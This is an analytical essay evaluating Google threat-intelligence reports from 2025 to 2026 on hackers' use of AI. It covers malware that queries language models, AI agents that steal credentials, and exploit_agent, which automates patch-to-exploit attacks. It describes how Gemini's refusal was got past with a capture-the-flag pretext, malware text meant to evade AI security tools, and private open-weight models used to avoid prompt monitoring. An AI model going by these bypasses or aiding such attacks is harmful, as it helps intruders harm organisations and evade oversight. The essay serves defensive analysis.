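In his Google essay, *AI and the future of national security*, Kent Walker relied on the sceptics' reading of the finding to claim that defenders were still ahead. He also drew on the more worried reading when he warned that this was true only "for now".

The finding does not show that defenders were ahead. GTIG studied only the attackers, so it could not compare what AI had done for them with what it had done for defenders. Hackers could also gain an advantage without novel capabilities by working faster than defenders could respond.

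Walker then asked the government for trade and export policies that would help American companies compete with China in building data centres and AI platforms. He also asked it to reform its purchasing rules so that it could adopt AI and cloud services more quickly, and to work more closely with companies on cyber defence, including by using AI to find flaws in widely used software.

GTIG's evidence is most relevant to the request for cooperation, since a company that can see hackers' prompts has information other defenders lack. The evidence has little bearing on export policy or purchasing rules, where Google, as a seller of AI and cloud services, had the most obvious commercial interest.

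## Whether the finding held in Google's later reports

Google found in January 2025 that Gemini made hackers more productive but didn't give them novel capabilities. By Google's own account, this stopped being true during 2025. Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) published an update in November 2025 and four more in 2026.

The later reports cannot be compared cleanly with the first because Google widened its evidence beyond Gemini's chat page. By May 2026, it was also using findings from Mandiant's break-in investigations and GTIG's wider research. Some apparent changes in hackers' behaviour may therefore be activity that the first study could not have detected.

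### Malware that asks a language model what to do

In November 2025, Google wrote that adversaries were no longer using AI "just for productivity gains". It based this on five malware families. Hackers had used three of them in real operations. Two of these, PROMPTSTEAL and QUIETVAULT, use a language model while running. The third, FRUITSHELL, has only one AI feature, which is text meant to get it past AI-based security tools. Google classed the other two families, PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTLOCK, as experimental.

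GTIG found APT28, a group backed by the Russian government, using malware called PROMPTSTEAL against Ukraine in June 2025. PROMPTSTEAL is disguised as an image generator and runs while the victim makes pictures. Malware normally contains the commands it will run, but this program contains plain-English requests, which it sends to a language model to get Windows commands for gathering details about the computer and copying documents. It runs whatever comes back and sends the results to the hackers.

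PROMPTSTEAL is a modest example of what Google means by a novel capability. Stealing documents is an old aim, and a competent programmer could have written the commands into the program. Having a model generate them instead probably helps the malware evade antivirus software, because the file contains no suspicious commands to detect. But the malware stops working properly if it loses access to the model, which APT28 probably reached with stolen credentials.

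Google could not have found PROMPTSTEAL in Gemini's records, because the malware used Qwen2.5-Coder, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. OpenAI had reported APT28 in 2024 under the name Forest Blizzard, so at least one Russian group kept using AI after losing its OpenAI accounts. That fits GTIG's suggestion that Russian hackers were using models other than Gemini.

PROMPTFLUX, a more ambitious program, was meant to send its own code to Gemini to be rewritten so that antivirus software would not recognise it. One variant was meant to do this every hour. However, its developer had switched off the function that updated its code, and Google conceded that PROMPTFLUX could not yet compromise a victim's device or network. It also depended on Gemini, so Google could disable the accounts behind it. Google argued that PROMPTFLUX mattered because it showed what hackers would try next, but it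 was weak evidence of what they could already do.

In the same update, Google repeatedly described state-backed groups' use of Gemini as similar to its January findings. APT42, for example, had tried to build a tool that would answer plain-language questions about personal data, such as who owned a phone number or where someone had travelled. A suspected Chinese group had asked for help with cloud systems it did not know well. The evidence most like the January 2025 data had barely changed, so the claim that hackers had moved beyond productivity gains rested on the malware.

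Gemini's safeguards worked less well than in 2024, when every copied jailbreak failed. A Chinese group asked Gemini to find weaknesses in a system it had broken into, and Gemini refused. When the group claimed to be taking part in a capture-the-flag exercise, a legitimate hacking competition, Gemini supplied information that could help exploit the system, and the group kept using the excuse. An Iranian group posing as a student mistakenly revealed the address of its control server and an encryption key by pasting in a script that contained them. Google used the information to disrupt the group's campaign.

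### A higher standard for "no breakthroughs"

In February 2026, Google wrote that it had not yet seen APT or IO groups achieve "breakthrough capabilities that fundamentally alter the threat landscape". This sounds like the January 2025 finding about novel capabilities, but it is less reassuring because a capability can be new without changing the whole field. PROMPTSTEAL would be an example of such a capability.

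Google had found another experimental program, HONESTCUE, which uses Gemini to write the code for the next stage of an infection. GTIG thought one person or a small group was probably still testing it, and noted that the program's prompt to Gemini was not malicious in itself.

The February update also began to connect prompts with what hackers did outside the chats, which the January 2025 report had rarely done. A group that GTIG calls UNC6418 used Gemini to look for particular email addresses and account credentials. Shortly afterwards, it targeted all of those accounts in a phishing campaign focused on Ukraine and the defence sector. This is good evidence that the group used the research in a real operation, although it doesn't show that the campaign succeeded or that the group needed Gemini to find the addresses.

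### A zero-day exploit developed with AI

In May 2026, Google reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed someone had developed with AI. A zero-day exploit uses a software flaw that the vendor doesn't yet know about. This one let anyone with a valid username and password skip the second login check on a popular tool for administering computers. Criminals planned to use it against many organisations at once. Google alerted the vendor and thought it might have prevented the attack.

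GTIG had "high confidence" that AI had helped find the flaw and write the exploit, though it did not believe the criminals had used Gemini. The code contained long explanatory notes, textbook formatting and an invented severity score, all typical of a language model. These are good signs that a model wrote the code, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, because a person could have found it and then asked a model for the code. GTIG added that models are good at spotting this kind of flaw, in which the developer had built in an exception that contradicted the login check. Conventional scanning tools mostly look for crashes and badly handled input instead.

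People were finding zero-days long before language models existed, so this capability was not new to attackers in general. It may have been new to these criminals, but Google described them only as "prominent" and did not say whether they could have found the flaw without help.

The May update also described a North Korean state-backed group, APT45, using AI on a scale that is hard to call a mere productivity gain. The group sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and check whether exploits for them worked. Google judged that APT45 would have found the resulting collection of exploits impractical to manage without AI. The work was familiar, but AI may have let the group do more of it than its staff could have done alone.

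### From asking for help to handing over the steps

In the January 2025 data, nearly all the hackers asked for advice, text or code to use themselves. By May 2026, GTIG had seen a suspected Chinese group direct AI agents against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. The agents could choose between scanning tools and check possible weaknesses with little supervision.

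Google focused its September 2026 update, *From Prompting to Autonomy*, on this change. Riley (2026) described the leading case in *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials*. A hacker who was probably after money broke into an organisation's cloud systems and set up an AI coding chatbot there with a prompt and written instructions for agents. The agents scanned for targets, collected login details, fixed problems as they arose and kept changing the internet addresses they worked from. They compromised thousands of credentials belonging to others in less than six hours.

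The hacker made the first break-in before the agents began, and stealing passwords was nothing new. But a person no longer had to notice each error and decide what to try next. In *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow*, Morris concluded from the September findings that attackers' advantage still came from efficiency. That conclusion resembles earlier descriptions of productivity gains, but in this case the agents were doing much of the work that hackers had previously used a chatbot to speed up.

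Google's evidence does not show state-backed groups leading this change. Criminals held the AI-developed zero-day exploit, and the credential thief also appeared to want money. A China-linked espionage group tried to use Gemini to design a system that would carry out the early steps of an intrusion on its own, but Riley reported that the group never got beyond trying to build it. The January 2025 finding was mainly about state-backed groups, so it did not cover the kinds of actors behind some of the most striking later cases.

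There is also more reason to think that Gemini's records miss careful hackers. According to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026), GTIG suspected a Chinese group called UNC6508 of running an open-weight model inside cloud systems it had broken into, where no AI company could monitor its prompts. The sceptics' reading of the January finding could not rule out this behaviour. John Hultquist, GTIG's chief analyst, told The Hacker News that "we can assume that all threat actors are using AI in some capacity". GTIG had only a partial view of these groups, but his assumption was reasonable by then.

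### Information operations

The original finding held longer in information operations. In November 2025, February 2026 and May 2026, Google reported that propagandists were still using Gemini for research, writing and translation, and that none of their attempts had produced a breakthrough. Google had not found the articles they generated with Gemini anywhere online. In September, Morris also reported no breakthroughs.

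By November 2026 some operators were using AI to build a campaign's infrastructure as well as its content. Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, reported that a commercial contractor was using Gemini to help build a platform meant to run more than 100,000 social media accounts from banks of phones in the cloud. The operators of a separate platform, aimed at political opinion in Europe and the Middle East, had asked for camera flaws in generated photographs to make them look like smartphone snaps. Both could make fake accounts harder to recognise. However, 100,000 accounts was the contractor's target, and a large network can still fail to attract real viewers, as DRAGONBRIDGE had.

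### exploit_agent

On 16 November 2026, Google published an update titled *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold*. Its main case was a system called exploit_agent, which GTIG found on a server the operator had left exposed to the internet.

When a software company releases a patch for a security flaw, anyone can compare the old code with the new. The comparison may reveal the flaw, which remains open on every machine without the patch. exploit_agent uses several language models to make these comparisons continuously for popular web applications. It infers what each patch fixed, writes an exploit and launches it without human approval.

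Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, reported that GTIG had not named a group or a state. The attribution to Russian speakers rests on comments in the code, including an instruction on where to enter the keys for the AI services. These comments suggest that the developer or operator speaks Russian, but they are not evidence that the Russian government was involved. Data on the server suggested that the main targets were French websites in media, entertainment and education.

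Kelli Vanderlee, a senior GTIG analyst, said in Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026) that the hackers had automated the whole sequence from discovering a flaw to gaining unauthorised access. GTIG also found stolen data on the server, so the operator had evidently broken into something. But the server also held conventional tools, including password-guessing scripts, which the operator could have used to obtain some of the data. Matthews (2026) noted in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* that Google did not disclose how many organisations exploit_agent had successfully attacked.

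### Whether a person was still involved

Otto wrote that AI had run the attack without a human in the loop "at any stage of the intrusion", but he quoted Google as claiming full automation only of "vulnerability discovery and exploitation". Those steps only get an attacker in. Neither Google's quoted claim nor Vanderlee's description covers the later stages of the attack.

In *Google*, an article for The Hill, Mancini (2026) reported that GTIG had placed the threat at "Stage 5", where AI carries out several parts of the attack lifecycle but at least one human operator is involved. This can be reconciled with the claim about having no human in the loop if that claim describes only what exploit_agent did once it was running. Someone had to set it up, give it access to language models and put it to work, but it could then go from a patch to an attack without asking that person for instructions.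 The evidence therefore supports the claim that exploitation was autonomous within an operation that a person had started, but not that an AI system conducted an entire intrusion alone.

How much has changed since September also depends on how one reads Google's earlier position. Riley reported then that GTIG had seen no fully autonomous attack pipelines used against real targets. CyberInsider, a security news site, reported more narrowly that GTIG had seen no pipeline that both discovered and exploited zero-days by itself. exploit_agent contradicts only the broader statement, because it works on flaws that vendors have already fixed, not zero-days.

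*Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) announced the November findings with the line "The era of autonomous attacks has arrived". It also promoted Google AI Threat Defense, a product that uses Gemini, so the description of what the group found is a better guide than the slogan.

### Known flaws, attacked faster

Hultquist was more restrained, telling reporters that attackers were mostly not using groundbreaking methods and were still going after "known, unfixed issues, just with much greater speed and scale". exploit_agent is a good example, since hackers were attacking machines with missing patches long before they had AI. Riley reported GTIG's view that attackers may even prefer patched flaws to zero-days when they use language models. A patch lets them search only the code that changed instead of the whole program.

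The attacks on PaperCut, which makes printer management software, show how little time this can leave companies to install a fix. In late August 2026, hackers exploited two zero-day flaws in its software. After the flaws became public, security researchers used language models to produce working exploits within a day. A campaign that began four days after disclosure reached hundreds of organisations. GreyNoise, a security firm that tracked it, believed the hackers had built their exploits with language models. At one organisation, the intruders gained control of an administrator account for the whole network within minutes.

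Faster work is not always effective, however. After the developers of PHP, a programming language for websites, patched two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Otto reported that most did not work and that AI had probably written them. GTIG also found that autonomous tools leave conspicuous traces, which for now makes them easier to detect.

Google counted 22 exploited zero-days in August 2026, compared with about 11 a month earlier in the year and an average of eight a month in 2025. The rise is hard to interpret, because a single month can be unusual and defenders may have become better at noticing such attacks. Google has not shown that AI caused the rise. The exploit_agent system cannot explain it, because it starts from patches and so does not look for zero-days.

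By November 2026, Google's original distinction had become two separate questions, whether the method of attack is new and whether a person has to carry it out. The methods were still mostly old, as Hultquist said, but the ability to run several steps without supervision was new. The same pattern had appeared outside Gemini a year earlier, when a Chinese state-backed group ran an espionage campaign largely through Claude. Anthropic considered the campaign distinctive because an AI agent had orchestrated the attack, rather than because it used many techniques.

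Installing patches still works against a system like exploit_agent because the flaws it uses are familiar. But the time available to install them may shrink from weeks to days or less, since an attack can begin without anyone at a keyboard. Hultquist concluded that defenders would need AI agents of their own. Google sells such tools, but the PaperCut timeline gives the argument some support independent of Google's claims.
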